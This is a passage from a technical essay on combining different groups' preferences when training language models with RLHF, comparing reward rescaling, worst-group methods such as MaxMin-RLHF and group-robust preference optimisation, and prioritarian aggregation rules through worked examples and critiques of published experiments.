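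Another way to fix the unit is to divide each group's reward by what the group could get if it had the policy to itself. In *MORAL*, Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022) learned a reward function from each expert's demonstrations, trained a policy to imitate that expert, and divided the reward by the absolute value of what the policy earned. In the example, the groups' best responses earn 6 and 2, so dividing by those numbers gives the same result as min–max rescaling. But the result depends on the zero point. If group 2's scores all rise by 6, its best response earns 8 instead of 2, its effective weight falls to a quarter of what it was, and A wins. Comparisons don't determine the zero point of a reward learned from them, so the groups' influence would be arbitrary too. This is less of a risk for Peschl and colleagues because they also learn the weights, from further comparisons. They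 normalise mainly so that no single comparison moves the estimated weights too far.

### Groups that hardly care

Rescaling can give a nearly indifferent group as much influence as one with a lot at stake. Suppose we divide group 2's scores by 100. Group 2 now prefers C to A only 50.5% of the time, and averaging the rewards as learned selects A by a wide margin. Min–max rescaling and z-scoring both undo the division, so B still wins, and group 1 loses two points of reward to accommodate a preference that barely shows in group 2's choices.

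Small differences can also arise by chance. If a group has no preference between two responses and its members compare them 400 times, the fitted reward difference will typically be about 0.1 in one direction or the other. Rescaling on those two responses stretches this error to the full range. Whenever there are only two responses, rescaling discards everything about a group except which one it prefers. Suppose two equally large groups disagree about X and Y. One favours X by 52 to 48, and the other favours Y by 90 to 10. After rescaling, the two groups cancel out, even though 69% of all the choices went to Y.

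A completely indifferent group has a standard deviation of zero, which makes the formula undefined. Ecoffet and Lehman add 0.000001 to the variance before taking its square root, so that an indifferent theory has no effect on the outcome. The constant does little to limit theories that are only nearly indifferent. A theory whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.01 keeps 99.5% of its full influence, compared with 71% at 0.001 and 10% at 0.0001. A larger constant would limit more of these theories, but to set it a developer has to decide what counts as a small spread for every group. That decision requires a common unit, and the rewards were rescaled because there wasn't one.

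Someone who favours equal say can answer that we don't know group 2 is indifferent. In the Bradley–Terry model, a narrow spread of rewards means that a group's choices were inconsistent. Its members may not care much, or they may care a lot but have answered in a hurry, misread the responses, or disagreed with one another. Rescaling would correctly undo the effect of haste if haste had halved the log-odds of all their choices, but if they really care half as much, it discards the information that the case for averaging relies on. The choice between the two positions depends heavily on which explanation is more common, and the more common explanation could differ from one group to the next.

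Part of the objection concerns whether a developer equalises the spread separately for each prompt or once across all prompts. Suppose two prompts each have the same two possible responses, X and Y, and the groups disagree on both prompts.

| | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 prefers X by | 6 | 1 |
| Group 2 prefers Y by | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Average as learned | X | X |
| Average, rescaled for each prompt | tie | tie |
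| Average, rescaled across both prompts | X | Y |

Averaging the rewards as learned gives group 1 its preferred outcome on both prompts. Rescaling prompt by prompt removes any sign that either group cares more about one prompt than the other. Rescaling across prompts keeps that information, so each group gets its preferred outcome on the prompt where it has more at stake by its own standards. Ecoffet and Lehman do the equivalent by measuring the variance of a theory's scores across the actions available in each situation, then averaging it over the situations the agent meets. A theory therefore has more influence in the situations that matter most by its standards. They criticise Nash voting because raising the stakes for one theory under that method may not increase its relative influence.

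Averaging the within-prompt variances also keeps arbitrary constants from changing a group's influence. As the first section explained, comparisons don't determine the constant added to a group's rewards on each prompt. If a developer instead computed one standard deviation over all scores for all prompts, adding 100 points to a group's scores on half the prompts would raise its standard deviation to at least 50. Dividing by that number would leave the group with almost no influence, even though none of its choices had changed.

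Rescaling across prompts still gives a group that cares only mildly about everything the same overall spread of rewards as any other group. Whether this is fair again depends on whether the group's preferences really are mild.

### A response that nobody wants

A group's range and standard deviation both depend on which responses the developer counts. Suppose we add a response D to the example, and group 1 scores it −20 and group 2 scores it 0.

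| Response | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average as learned | Average, rescaled without D | Average, rescaled with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | **3** | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | **0.58** | 0.71 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | **0.88** |
| D | −20 | 0 | −10 | – | 0.00 |

Neither group wants D, and no rule in the table selects it. Yet adding it changes the range-rescaled average's choice from B to C, which is group 2's favourite and group 1's least favourite of the original three. Group 1's range grows from 6 to 26, so rescaling shrinks its gaps between A, B and C, and its share of the effective weight drops from 25% to 7%. Group 1 loses most of its influence over the choice among the acceptable responses because it strongly dislikes D. A milder dislike would also be enough, since C wins whenever group 1 scores D below −2.

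This also gives group 1 a reason to lie. If its members pretended to find D no worse than C, the average would return to B, and they would gain four points. A developer would then not know that D is terrible for them. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, unless one party dictates the result, every normalisation that leads to a Pareto outcome (one in which nobody can do better without someone else doing worse) is vulnerable to lying and violates independence of irrelevant alternatives.

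Z-scoring is also sensitive to D, but the effect depends on how often D occurs. If the developer counts all four responses equally, group 1's standard deviation rises to 10.3 and C wins again. If the developer instead estimates the standard deviations from the reference model's samples, and that model gives A, B and C equally often, C wins once D makes up more than about one sample in 120. Under min–max rescaling, a single D is enough for C to win. Z-scoring is therefore safer for a language model, which could produce almost any response but produces most of them very rarely.

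Rescaling can leave a group worse off than if the policy had never been trained. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) objects to variance normalisation on such grounds, and gives a two-player game in which one player should expect to lose by accepting the compromise. Group 1 loses in the same way here. If the reference model produces D 1% of the time and divides the rest equally between the other responses, group 1 expects 3.1 points from the reference model and gets none from a policy that always produces C. Averaging the rewards as learned can also leave a group worse off. It selects A, which gives group 2 nothing, while the reference model would give it about one point on average.

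Dhillon and Mertens accept the dependence on other options and think it unavoidable. Their abstract opens with a quotation that explains why. To say that one person's preference between two options is stronger than another person's, we have to look at how each of them compares those options with further ones. Group 1's two-point gap between A and B is large or small only in relation to another option, which was C in the original example and is D in the extended one. Ecoffet and Lehman take a similar view. Arrow's theorem forces them to give up one desirable property, and they look for the least damaging way to do so. In their experiments, variance voting was less resistant to irrelevant alternatives than Nash voting, which they suspect gives up Pareto efficiency instead.

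I find no flaw in this defence, but it holds only if you have already rejected the learned unit.

Averaging the rewards as learned selects A with or without D, because their scale depends on how consistently people choose, not on which responses are listed. A developer who does rescale can at least fix the list in advance, so that a new response can't shift the balance between groups during training.

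### Freezing the statistics

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quark Medical Alignment*, fix the list in this way for a medical question-answering model at Alibaba. They combine several rewards, including rules that return 0 or 1 and unbounded scores from reward models. Before reinforcement learning starts, they sample responses from the fine-tuned model, their reference model, and compute each reward's mean and standard deviation. They use these frozen statistics to z-score every later reward, then clip the result, for example to between −5 and 5. In 2019, OpenAI similarly normalised a single reward on the reference model's outputs. With several rewards, freezing the statistics also fixes the balance between them.

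Xu and colleagues freeze the statistics because the policy changes quickly early in training, and statistics computed from its latest responses would change with it, as would the objective. In the three-response example, when the policy produces all three equally often, z-scoring multiplies group 2's scores by 3.1 relative to group 1's, and B wins. If the policy drifts towards producing only A and B, in equal shares, recomputing the statistics lowers the factor to 2, and A and B tie. If it drifts towards B and C instead, the factor rises to 4, and B and C tie. Freezing the statistics keeps the factor at 3.1, so B still wins.

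Even with freezing, the groups' rewards may have unequal spreads on responses that the trained policy gives but the reference model hardly ever gave. Clipping limits the score of an outlier such as D only after D has affected the standard deviation. Xu and colleagues also compute each standard deviation over responses to many prompts together, so arbitrary constants for each prompt can distort it for any reward they learned from comparisons alone. Their rewards represent qualities such as correctness and formatting, not groups of people, so they demonstrate the procedure but do not test its effect on groups.

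Xu and colleagues also tried to enforce equality during training, by adjusting the weights until each reward's average score made up the same share of the total. The weights and scores oscillated, and at least one rarely triggered reward collapsed late in training. They attribute this to formatting being easier to learn than medical reasoning. As formatting scores rose, the method cut the weight on formatting and raised the weight on reasoning, which the model couldn't yet do well. Formatting then got worse, and the cycle began again. This is weak evidence against equal spread, because the method equalised average scores, which, unlike spread, change when the zero point shifts. They replaced the method with unequal weights that favour rewards still below target and discount rewards that overlap with others. They kept the frozen scale, so comparing the two weighting schemes doesn't show what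 freezing contributed.

### What a Pareto front can hide

One experiment might suggest that the choice of normalisation hardly matters. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) trains one model to follow whatever weighting the user states in the prompt, such as 80% harmless and 20% helpful. During training, an adversary chooses which weightings the model practises, shifting towards those it currently performs worst on. Because the rewards have different scales, the adversary compares them using a surrogate score between 0 and 1 for each reward, which is roughly how often a response would beat the others in its batch. Replacing this score with min–max rescaling, which requires knowing each reward's range in advance, gave close results over five training runs on two pairs of objectives, harmlessness against helpfulness and humour against helpfulness.

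But they used the surrogate only to score the adversary. The policy learned from the weighted sum of the raw rewards, so the experiment compares two ways of choosing practice material, not two units for the rewards that the policy maximises.

Lee and colleagues also report their results as Pareto fronts. A Pareto front is the set of achievable trade-offs in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. To trace one, they give the trained model eleven weightings, from all the weight on one objective to all of it on the other, and plot the average rewards. If two methods' fronts lie close together, the methods can reach similar trade-offs, though possibly at different weightings.

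In the example with A, B and C, all three responses lie on the front. Suppose we sweep group 2's weight from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and give group 1 the rest. With the scores as learned, A wins up to a weight of 0.6, B wins at 0.7, B and C tie at 0.8, and C wins above that. After min–max rescaling, A wins up to 0.3, A and B tie at 0.4, B wins at 0.5, and C wins from 0.6 upwards. Both sweeps find the same three responses, so in the original units their fronts are identical and have the same hypervolume, a common measure of a front's quality that gives the area between the front and a fixed reference point. At equal weights, however, rescaling changes the selected response from A to B, which lowers group 1's reward from six points to four and raises group 2's from zero to one.

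This relabelling may be only a nuisance for a user who can try several weightings and keep the one they like. But a developer who trains a single policy for everyone picks one weighting and gets one point on the front. To see how normalisation affected each group, the developer would have to keep that weighting fixed and compare the group's expected reward, on its original scale, with and without normalisation.

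## The case for serving the worst-off group first

Averaging lets a large gain for one group outweigh a loss to another. Egalitarians object when the loss falls on those already worst off. The philosopher John Rawls argued that inequalities in a society's basic institutions are just only if they benefit its least advantaged members. Social choice theorists use a simpler, related idea called the egalitarian rule, which applies the worst-group rule to individuals. Chakraborty and colleagues adopt it for language models because they want a policy that isn't biased against minorities.

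Under this rule, neither the size of a group nor the size of its gain matters. In the Pell Grant example, suppose the poorer students are worse off whether or not the chatbot mentions the grant. The rule then favours mentioning it, even if those students make up 1% of users and gain a tenth of a point each.

A different argument starts from ignorance about the weights. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, note that developers often don't know how much each objective should count, and propose preparing for the least favourable weights. With non-negative weights that add up to one,

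min over w of Σ w_g E[r_g] = min over g of E[r_g],

because a weighted average can't fall below its lowest term, and equals that term when all the weight is on it. In the three-response example, the best lottery for the worse-off group gives both groups 1.6 points, so its average is 1.6 under any weights. Response A could average anything from 0 to 6. This protects a developer who has the wrong weights but not one who has the wrong units, since multiplying group 2's scores by five changed the best lottery.

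Averaging requires us to compare the sizes of gains and losses across groups. To choose between single responses, the egalitarian rule only requires us to compare levels, so that we can tell which group is worse off. If we replaced every score in the three-response example with its square root, the response with the highest average would change from A to B, but B would have the highest minimum either way. The egalitarian rule should therefore appeal to anyone who distrusts learned intensities. However, we can learn differences in reward from comparisons between responses, but not levels, so the data suit averaging better.

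### How MaxMin-RLHF finds the groups and trains the policy

Chakraborty and colleagues' method, MaxMin-RLHF, has two stages. It first learns a mixture of reward models by expectation–maximisation, after the developer has chosen the number of groups. For each person and each reward model r_u, the algorithm computes the probability that the model gives to all of that person's choices together:

Π σ(r_u(x, y⁺) − r_u(x, y⁻)),

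where the product runs over the person's comparisons. Each person joins the group whose model gives the highest product. The algorithm then refits the reward models to their new groups and repeats both steps until they converge.

This is a hard assignment, meaning each person belongs to exactly one group at a time. If one model gives a person's choices a probability of 0.48 and another gives them 0.45, the first model gets all of that person's comparisons. A soft assignment would divide the comparisons almost evenly between the two models.

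Because the products depend on the unit of each reward model, the algorithm can put people with the same preferences into different groups. Suppose two reward models both favour X over Y, the first by one point and the second by three. The first predicts that people choose X 73% of the time, and the second predicts 95%. Someone who chooses X in at least nine of ten such comparisons joins the second group, and someone who chooses it seven or eight times joins the first. Both groups prefer X but differ in how consistently they choose it.

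The published test was easier than that. GPT-4 simulated 60 training users from two groups with opposite instructions, and the algorithm placed all of them correctly within four rounds.

The second stage trains the policy in a loop:

1. Estimate each group's expected reward under the current policy.
2. Find the group with the lowest expected reward.
3. Update the policy to raise that group's reward, less the KL penalty, and return to step 1.

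The researchers update the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far the policy moves at each step. The KL penalty depends only on the policy, so it doesn't affect which group ranks lowest.

Suppose the policy in the three-response example starts by giving each response equally often. Group 1's expected score is 3.3 points and group 2's is 1, so the loop trains on group 2's reward and makes C more likely. Eventually group 1's expected score falls below group 2's, and the loop switches to group 1's reward. If the steps are small and there is no KL penalty, the policy ends up close to the lottery that gives both groups 1.6 points.

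Which group the loop picks depends on how the rewards are scaled. Chakraborty and colleagues don't report, in the paper or its appendix, how they scaled them before taking the minimum, and the paper doesn't link to code that could show this. If they centred each reward model, the minimum would pick the group that had gained least relative to that centre. If they used the raw outputs, the choice would be partly arbitrary.

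Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, acknowledge that the zero point is arbitrary, but say that comparisons across groups become well defined if every reward is a linear function of a response's features. Linearity isn't quite enough, because if some weighting of the features gives every response to a prompt the same nonzero score, we can add that weighting to one group's reward without changing any of the group's predicted choices. Even if no such weighting exists, the zero point depends on how a language model represents text, which has no connection with how well off a group is.

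### What the experiments compare

The smaller of the two language experiments used GPT-2 and the film review groups described earlier, in which the minority that wanted short reviews supplied 20% of the data. The pooled policy had ignored that preference, but the MaxMin policy produced reviews that were positive and short. Averaging two separate reward models might have worked as well, since the groups' preferences didn't conflict, but the researchers didn't test that.

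The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an openly available model with seven billion parameters, and three pairs of opposed groups. In the third pair, group P3A wanted friendly, funny answers and group P3B wanted unfriendly ones. GPT-4 also judged the results, comparing each trained model's answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each trained model won according to each group's preferences. The A groups were the majority in the pooled models with unequal ratios.

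| Group | Preference | MaxMin-RLHF | Pooled, 1:1 | Pooled, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1A | Simple enough for a young pupil | 57.50 | 56.00 | 55.11 |
| P1B | Only a PhD student could follow | 60.00 | 51.97 | 45.08 |
| P2A | Concise | 54.50 | 53.73 | 53.96 |
| P2B | Very informative | 56.00 | 54.00 | 45.98 |
| P3A | Friendly and funny | 57.78 | 55.85 | 56.00 |
| P3B | Unfriendly | 55.56 | 52.62 | 45.00 |

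For P3B, MaxMin-RLHF leads the 10:1 pooled model by 10.6 percentage points. With 50 prompts, each model's win rate p has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/50), or about 7 points. If the two results were independent, their difference would have a standard error of 9.9 points and a 95% interval from about −9 to +30. Both models answered the same prompts, which could narrow the interval, but the interval would still include zero unless the correlation between their results exceeded about 0.7. The true counts are also uncertain, because 55.56% of 50 isn't a whole number. That percentage would fit 25 wins out of 45, which would make the standard error slightly larger.

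The three minority groups together give stronger evidence. Their average lead over the 10:1 models is 11.8 points, with a standard error of 5.7 if all the results are independent, so the interval just excludes zero.

But this comparison may exaggerate the benefit of the worst-group rule. The paper describes the users behind the MaxMin reward models as evenly divided between the two groups, and it gives only one set of MaxMin results. The closest match is therefore the 1:1 pooled model, which also had balanced data. On average, the minority groups do 4.3 points better under MaxMin than under that model, a difference of less than one standard error.

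All the baselines also use a pooled reward, so MaxMin-RLHF differs from them both in learning separate rewards and in taking the minimum. To isolate the effect of taking the minimum, the researchers would have had to train another policy on the average of the same separate rewards.

### When the minority is small

Mukherjee and colleagues reran the film review experiment with minority shares from 1% to 20%. The minority's score fell as its share shrank. With MaxMin-RLHF, the two groups came close to parity only when the minority's share reached about 20%, the share Chakraborty and colleagues had used.

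Mukherjee and colleagues give a statistical explanation. MaxMin-RLHF fits each group's reward model only to that group's comparisons, so a small group gets an inaccurate model, and the policy is then trained on its errors. Their method, SharedRep-RLHF, keeps the worst-group rule but changes the reward models. A layer fitted to everyone's comparisons extracts features that the groups share, and each group has its own weights on those features.

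They compared the two methods on film reviews and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The film review groups were new. The majority wanted brevity, and the minority mostly wanted positive sentiment. On GSM8K, the majority mostly wanted brevity, and the minority mostly wanted answers that ask guiding questions. The table gives the minority's average score. A MaxMin policy trained on the true rewards scored 0.81 on film reviews and 0.41 on GSM8K.

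| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | GSM8K, MaxMin | GSM8K, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

On film reviews, SharedRep-RLHF does better than MaxMin-RLHF at every minority share tested. On GSM8K it does better up to 10%, but MaxMin-RLHF does better at 15% and 20%, perhaps because the minority then has enough data of its own and shared features lower its score. MaxMin-RLHF scores higher at 1% than at 5%, which a shortage of data can't explain, so training may vary a good deal from run to run.

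Mukherjee and colleagues were promoting a rival method. They also assumed that the groups were known, so they did not test the assignment algorithm. Their results still show that a worst-group rule can fail the group it is meant to protect when that group's reward model is poor. These results don't count against the rule itself, because both methods use it.

The theory in the same paper is less reliable. The claimed proof that SharedRep-RLHF is better assumes that every reward model under consideration separates all the responses to at least one prompt by a fixed margin. No such margin exists, because one of those models scores every response zero. Another result, on the number of comparisons needed to identify the worst-off group, relies on a lemma that this group is the one whose own optimal policy is most spread out across responses. The lemma can't hold in general, because raising or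 lowering group 2's scores by six points in the three-response example changes which group is worst off without changing either group's optimal policy.

### Replacing the lowest reward with the highest loss

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the worst-group idea without fitting reward models. They build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues derived from the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty. Solving that formula for the reward gives

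r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

The Bradley–Terry loss contains only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so log Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss that depends on the policy alone:

L(π) = −E[log σ(β log(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)))].

Developers can minimise this directly on the comparisons. Relative to the reference model, training makes the chosen response more likely and the alternative less likely.

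Ordinary DPO minimises the average loss over all comparisons, so a group with more data counts for more. Group-robust preference optimisation instead computes a loss L_g for each group and solves

min over π of max over g of L_g(π) = min over π of max over α of Σ α_g L_g(π),

where the weights α_g are non-negative and add up to one. The two forms are equal because the largest weighted average puts all its weight on the highest loss. The second form describes a game in which one player chooses the policy and the other chooses the weights.

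The algorithm plays both sides in turn. It draws a comparison at random from the whole dataset, notes which group g it came from, and calculates the loss ℓ. It then multiplies that group's weight by

exp(η · ℓ · N / N_g)

and rescales all the weights so that they add up to one. Here η is a step size, N is the number of comparisons in the dataset and N_g is the number from group g. Finally, it updates the policy to reduce ℓ, multiplying the update by α_g · N / N_g. (The printed algorithm omits the minus sign from the loss, which would reverse both updates.)

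The factor N / N_g corrects for group size. A group with 20% of the data comes up in one draw out of five, but each of its losses is multiplied by five. A group with 80% comes up four times as often, but each of its losses is multiplied by only 1.25. Over many draws, the two groups' weights therefore respond to their average losses, not to how much data they have.

Suppose two groups start with equal weights and their losses are 0.9 and 0.5. With η = 0.5, and ignoring sampling noise, the first group's weight rises to 55% after one step. If the losses stayed the same, it would reach 88% after ten steps. The weights reflect accumulated losses, so a group that has had high losses for a long time keeps a high weight for a while after it improves.

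Correcting for size makes training noisier, because a small group's updates are rare and large. Ramesh and colleagues prove that, for certain convex losses, the error of the averaged policy shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of steps. Their bound also depends on the smallest group's share of the data, so halving that share about doubles the number of steps needed for the same guarantee.

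The method avoids that problem with MaxMin-RLHF because its loss doesn't depend on any group's zero point. However, a group with a high loss isn't necessarily the group with the lowest reward.

The two methods also solve different problems. MaxMin-RLHF trains one shared policy that gives everyone the same distribution of answers to a prompt. Ramesh and colleagues include the group's identity in the prompt, so the policy can answer each group differently. In the three-response example, their policy could give A to group 1 and C to group 2, so neither would have to compromise. Ramesh and colleagues prove that, when the prompt identifies the group, the ordinary optimal policy is also optimal under the worst-group rule. The rule therefore makes a difference only because real models have limited capacity, data and training time.

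### Tests on synthetic groups and five countries

Ramesh and colleagues first tested their method on synthetic data with two groups, eight actions and 300 comparisons. They compared it with ordinary training and with importance sampling, which weights each comparison inversely to the size of its group. They ran both DPO and identity preference optimisation (IPO), a variant that uses a squared loss to aim for a fixed gap between the chosen and alternative responses.

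When the groups differed only in size, in a ratio of 20 to 80, the group-robust method did slightly better than importance sampling. When the groups were the same size but one had comparisons harder to learn from, importance sampling had no effect, but the group-robust method lowered the worst group's loss. The method's adaptive weights are therefore more useful when groups differ in difficulty than when they differ only in size. The researchers say their method has no significant advantage when groups are similar in both size and difficulty.

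In the main synthetic setup, each action has the same reward for both groups. The formulas list the features in opposite orders for the two groups and reverse the reward weights to match. The conflict arises only because the policy has to use one set of weights for both orderings.

Another test in the appendix, where the groups share features but have different rewards, comes closer to a real disagreement. In that test, the group-robust version of DPO still had the lowest worst-group error, measured as the reward a group loses when the policy picks the wrong action. But the group-robust version of IPO overfitted when the groups differed in difficulty, lowering the worst group's loss but producing larger reward errors than ordinary IPO.

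The test on real opinions used Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, and survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Each prompt named a country and asked for its people's opinion on a question, and the model answered with the letter of an option. For each question, the chosen response was the country's most common answer, and the alternative was another option picked at random. An answer given by 40% of a country's respondents was treated the same as one given by 90%, so the data contained little information about intensity.

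Over five training runs, group-robust IPO gave the worst-off group a lower loss and higher accuracy than ordinary IPO did, and narrowed the gap between the best and worst groups. The paper shows these results mainly as plots, and each country's test set has only about 30 to 70 questions.

The two groups that did worst were already behind before preference training. If the groups are numbered in the order the paper lists the countries, they were Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data of the five and Egypt the third most, so a shortage of data doesn't explain why they were behind. The result suggests that extra training weight can help a group whose answers are hard for the model to predict. It is weak evidence about how to combine conflicting rewards, because the model could give each country its own answer.

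### Choosing among sampled responses

A developer can also apply a worst-group rule without retraining the model. In best-of-K decoding, the model generates K responses to a prompt, reward models score them, and the user sees only the best. *Group Robust Best-of-K Decoding of Language Models for Pluralistic Alignment* (Yoon, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) uses this procedure to maximise the lowest score from several reward models. Its "group" is a set of criteria, such as harmlessness, helpfulness and conciseness, but the arithmetic is the same when each reward model represents a group of people.

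In its simplest form, the rule returns the response whose lowest score is highest. In the three-response example, it returns B and misses the gain from a lottery, because it judges each response separately. For the same reason, it can't make up for a poor answer to one prompt with a good answer to another. It is also more sensitive to arbitrary zero points, because shifting the zero point on any single prompt could change which response it picks.

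The later method of Son and colleagues builds a response in blocks of text. At each step it samples K candidate blocks and uses learned value functions to predict the final reward for each candidate on every objective. It then calculates the least favourable weights and keeps the block with the highest weighted value. When a block is a complete response, the method is a form of best-of-K. The researchers report that it achieves higher worst-case rewards and win rates than their baselines on datasets with up to ten objectives.

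Keeping only the highest-valued candidate loses part of the theoretical guarantee. The proof concerns a policy that samples responses at random, and the least favourable weights correspond to that policy. In the three-response example, if the candidates include A, B and C equally often, those weights always give group 1 less than 0.2, whatever the strength of the KL penalty. With these weights, C has the highest weighted value, so the method returns C and group 1 gets nothing. With few candidates, random sampling would restore some variety.

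### The cost to everyone else

The usual objection to the egalitarian rule is that a small gain for the worst-off group can justify any loss to the others. In the three-response example, moving from A to the best lottery raises group 2's score from 0 to 1.6 but lowers group 1's from 6 to 1.6, so the average falls from 3 to 1.6. The rule would choose the same lottery even if group 1 had a hundred times as many members.

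The published figures for MaxMin-RLHF show almost no loss for the majority group. In the Tulu2-7B experiment, the majority group's win rate was at most 1.05 percentage points below that of the best pooled model, a gap well within the sampling error. The average of the two groups' win rates was higher under MaxMin-RLHF than under the best pooled model in all three pairs. On P3, for example, it was 56.7%, compared with 54.2%.

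These figures can't rule out that serving the worst-off group first lowers average reward. A policy that exactly maximised average reward would, by definition, have an average at least as high as the worst-group policy's, given the same KL penalty. The pooled models fell short because pooling doesn't maximise the average of the groups' rewards, because training was imperfect, or by chance. Measuring any loss in average reward would require using the same separate reward models for both rules, and none of the MaxMin-RLHF, SharedRep-RLHF or group-robust preference experiments described here does so.

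Serving the worst-off group first could hurt the other groups much more if one group can't benefit from training. Suppose the assignment algorithm puts careless annotators, who choose at random, into a group of their own. Their reward model gives every response nearly the same score, say −1. If the other groups always score above that, the careless group is always the worst off, and no policy can raise its score. The policy can then improve only the KL penalty, so training keeps it at the reference model and no group gains anything. The annotators' choices are equally compatible with a score of 3 for every response, but with that score the group would have had no effect on the best lottery in the three-response example.

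Ramesh and colleagues concede that their worst-group objective may be too conservative and may reduce average performance. They suggest mixing the objective with the average loss, but they don't report how much it reduces average performance.

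## Rules between the average and the worst-off group

Averaging counts a one-point gain the same whichever group receives it, while the worst-group rule counts only gains to the group furthest behind. A compromise is to count every group's gains but give more weight to gains for groups that have less. Philosophers call this view prioritarianism.

The usual way to build such a rule is to pass each group's reward through a function f that rises more and more slowly, then add up the results. A small gain counts in proportion to the slope of f at the group's current reward. If f is the square root, for example, a group with one point gets twice the weight of a group with four. A straight line gives the average, and a function that bends very sharply comes close to the worst-group rule. The unit of reward affects how much f bends between two groups, and the zero point affects where each group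 falls on the curve.

### An exponential rule

In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) combine N reward functions using a family of rules with one parameter, α:

Agg_α(r) = (1/α) · log((1/N) Σ exp(α · r_i)) if α ≠ 0,

Agg_0(r) = (1/N) Σ r_i.

As α falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest reward, and as α rises towards infinity, it approaches the highest. Negative values of α therefore give compromises between the average and the lowest reward. The table shows the results for some of these values in the three-response example.

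| α | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | **3** | 2.5 | 1 |
| −0.1 | **2.56** | 2.39 | 0.95 |
| −1 | 0.69 | **1.64** | 0.57 |
| −10 | 0.07 | **1.07** | 0.07 |
| −∞ (minimum) | 0 | **1** | 0 |

A small gain for group i has weight exp(α · r_i) / Σ exp(α · r_j). With two groups and α = −1, the group that is behind gets 73% of the weight if the gap is one point and 99.8% if it is six points.

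These weights depend on α multiplied by the gap between the groups, so the unit matters even when all groups share it. Multiplying every reward by c gives

Agg_α(c · r) = c · Agg_{cα}(r),

which has the same effect on the choice as multiplying α by c. In the example, the rule switches from A to B at α = −0.155. A developer who sets α to −0.1 gets A, but if both reward models happened to produce scores twice as large, the same setting would give B. With scores a hundred times as large, the rule would be almost indistinguishable from the minimum. Neither the average nor the worst-group rule reacts in this way to a shared change of unit.

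Adding the same constant to every group's rewards doesn't affect the choice, but adding a constant c to only one group's rewards multiplies that group's term in the sum by exp(αc), which acts like a change of weight. If α is −1 and group 2's rewards all rise by six points, its term shrinks by a factor of about 400 and A wins. As the first section explained, that shift would not show up in any comparison.

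Park and colleagues also give a version without the outer logarithm, (1/(Nα)) Σ (exp(α · r_i) − 1), and treat it as equivalent because the logarithm preserves order. The same single response maximises both versions, but their optimal policies differ under a KL penalty. With α = −1, β = 1 and a reference model that assigns the three responses equal probability, the optimal policy produces B 58% of the time with the logarithm and 41% without it.

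The zero point also creates a problem for a theorem in the paper. Park and colleagues consider people who report a probability for each answer instead of choosing one. They make the pooled probability of an answer proportional to (Σ P_i^α)^(1/α). In Theorem 4.3, they state that this is equivalent to combining rewards with Agg_α if everyone's rewards have the same lower bound and choices follow the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two options. In the three-response example, both groups' lowest score is zero, but the two methods give different results. With α = −1, combining the rewards gives A, B and C probabilities of 22%, 58% and 20%, while pooling the probabilities gives 50%, 49% and 1%.

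They differ because each group's probabilities must add up to one, so turning scores into probabilities lowers all of group 1's scores by 6.1 points and all of group 2's by 2.4. Pooling probabilities therefore normalises the scores by fixing each group's zero point. The theorem would hold if the sum of exp(r) over the answers were the same for everyone.

Near the worst-group end of the family, one person can control the outcome. In an example from the paper, one labeller gives the first of two answers a probability of 60% and everyone else gives it 20%. When α is minus infinity, the pooled probability is 33%. By reporting 87%, the first labeller can raise it to their own 60%, however many people disagree. Park and colleagues propose charging labellers for the effect of their reports on others, and prove that this makes honesty the best strategy.

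In their language experiment, they used the rule to combine rewards for the accuracy, coverage and coherence of summaries, at five values of α. They report only sample outputs, which don't show how much any reward rose or fell.

### A fixed bonus for the worst group

To mix the worst-group loss with the average loss, Ramesh and colleagues use a trade-off parameter χ. If χ is the share given to the worst group, the objective is

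(1 − χ) · average loss + χ · highest group loss.

With two groups of equal size, the worse-off group gets a weight of (1 + χ)/2 and the other gets (1 − χ)/2. A group that is slightly behind gets the same weight as one that is far behind, and the weights swap as soon as the other group falls behind.

We can apply the same mixture to expected rewards in the three-response example. The rule picks A if χ is below one third and B if χ is between one third and 0.6. Above 0.6, it picks the same lottery as the worst-group rule. Therefore, a developer who sets χ to 0.7, hoping to keep some concern for the average, gets the worst-group policy.

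Unlike α, χ keeps its meaning when every group's unit changes by the same factor. Changing only one group's unit can still alter the choice. Shifting one group's zero point can also alter it when the mixture uses rewards, but the losses in the group-robust method avoid this problem.

### Thresholds

Another approach is to decide what level of reward is good enough. In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) transform each reward before adding it to the others:

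IRT(r) = U(r − τ + 1) if r > τ,

IRT(r) = b(r − τ) if r ≤ τ,

where U(x) = (x^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ), or log x if γ = 1.

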